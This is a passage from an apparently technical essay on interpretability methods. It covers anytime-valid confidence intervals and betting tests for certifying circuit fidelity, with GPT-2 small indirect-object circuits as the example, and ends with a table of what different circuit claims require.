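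Another objection comes from pragmatic researchers, who would judge an explanation by whether it helps with a well-chosen practical task, not by whether it is the only one possible. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task carries over to another only if it rules out explanations that work on the first and fail on the second. This seems right for a safety monitor that has to work on unfamiliar prompts. But to make a model refuse one known type of request, a circuit that does so reliably may be good enough.

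### Tests that allow for looking early

Researchers often watch results come in and stop when they look convincing, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too optimistic. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes intervals that stay valid however often someone looks. The researcher first fixes the prompts, the interventions and a score between 0 and 1. The target is the average score, θ. A simple version of the method gives, after n samples, the interval

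average so far ± √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²).

The δₙ add up to δ over all n, so with δ = 0.05 there is at least a 95% chance that every interval in the series contains θ. After 2,000 samples the margin is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for an interval that is valid for only one look at the data.

A sharper version tests each possible value m of the average by simulating bets against it. For each m, it starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies that capital by 1 + λ(Y − m) after each score Y, choosing the stake λ from earlier scores only. If m is correct, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the method discards any m whose capital reaches 20. This works best when the scores vary little.

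Asiaee applied both versions to indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small. The score was the share of the normal logit difference restored when the circuit's heads took their clean values in a corrupted run. The betting method needed 102 samples to certify that a 13-head circuit restored at least 90% on average, and 110 to certify the same for a circuit of only three heads. Both claims are sound, but the two circuits can't both be the one circuit for the task. Asiaee acknowledges that the method estimates a quantity but doesn't establish whether that quantity identifies the right structure.

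The certificate also depends on the interventions chosen. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee kept half of the 512 units in one layer and swapped values between images. The reduced network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Scores must also have limits, so Asiaee counts any recovery above 100% as 100%. For circuits, this can hide an important omission, because a circuit that recovers more than 100% may be missing heads that normally suppress the answer.

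### Claims and what they need

The table below lists four common claims. Its figures come from the example network, where W is the head and H→W→R→Y is the route. The figures for sufficiency and dependence should be compared with the total effect of 7. "This is the mechanism" has no single number because it is also a claim about every rival explanation.

| Claim | Quantity needed | Example network | Assumptions |
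|---|---|---|---|
| "This head matters" | Change in the output when the head alone is patched, measured in both directions | 5 when restored, 6 when removed | The two prompts differ in the intended cause. The tested prompts represent those the claim covers. No effect in either direction doesn't prove irrelevance, as the five voters show. |
| "This route is sufficient" | Output when only this route carries the source value and all others stay at base | 2 of 7, so not sufficient | The same assumptions about prompts. The software really holds every other route fixed, including those through MLPs. The unusual mixture of values doesn't trigger behaviour absent from normal runs. |
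| "The behaviour depends on this route" | Loss when only this route returns to its base value in a run on the source input | 4 of 7 | The same as for sufficiency, plus a statement of whether backups could respond. A small loss may mean that another route took over. |
| "This is the mechanism" | Agreement between the circuit and the model under a stated set of interventions, including joint ones, and failure of every rival in a stated class | All three routes, with their interactions | The interventions are rich enough to separate the rivals. The class of rivals includes the true explanation. The nodes carry the concepts that their labels name. The result is stable across prompts and search settings. |
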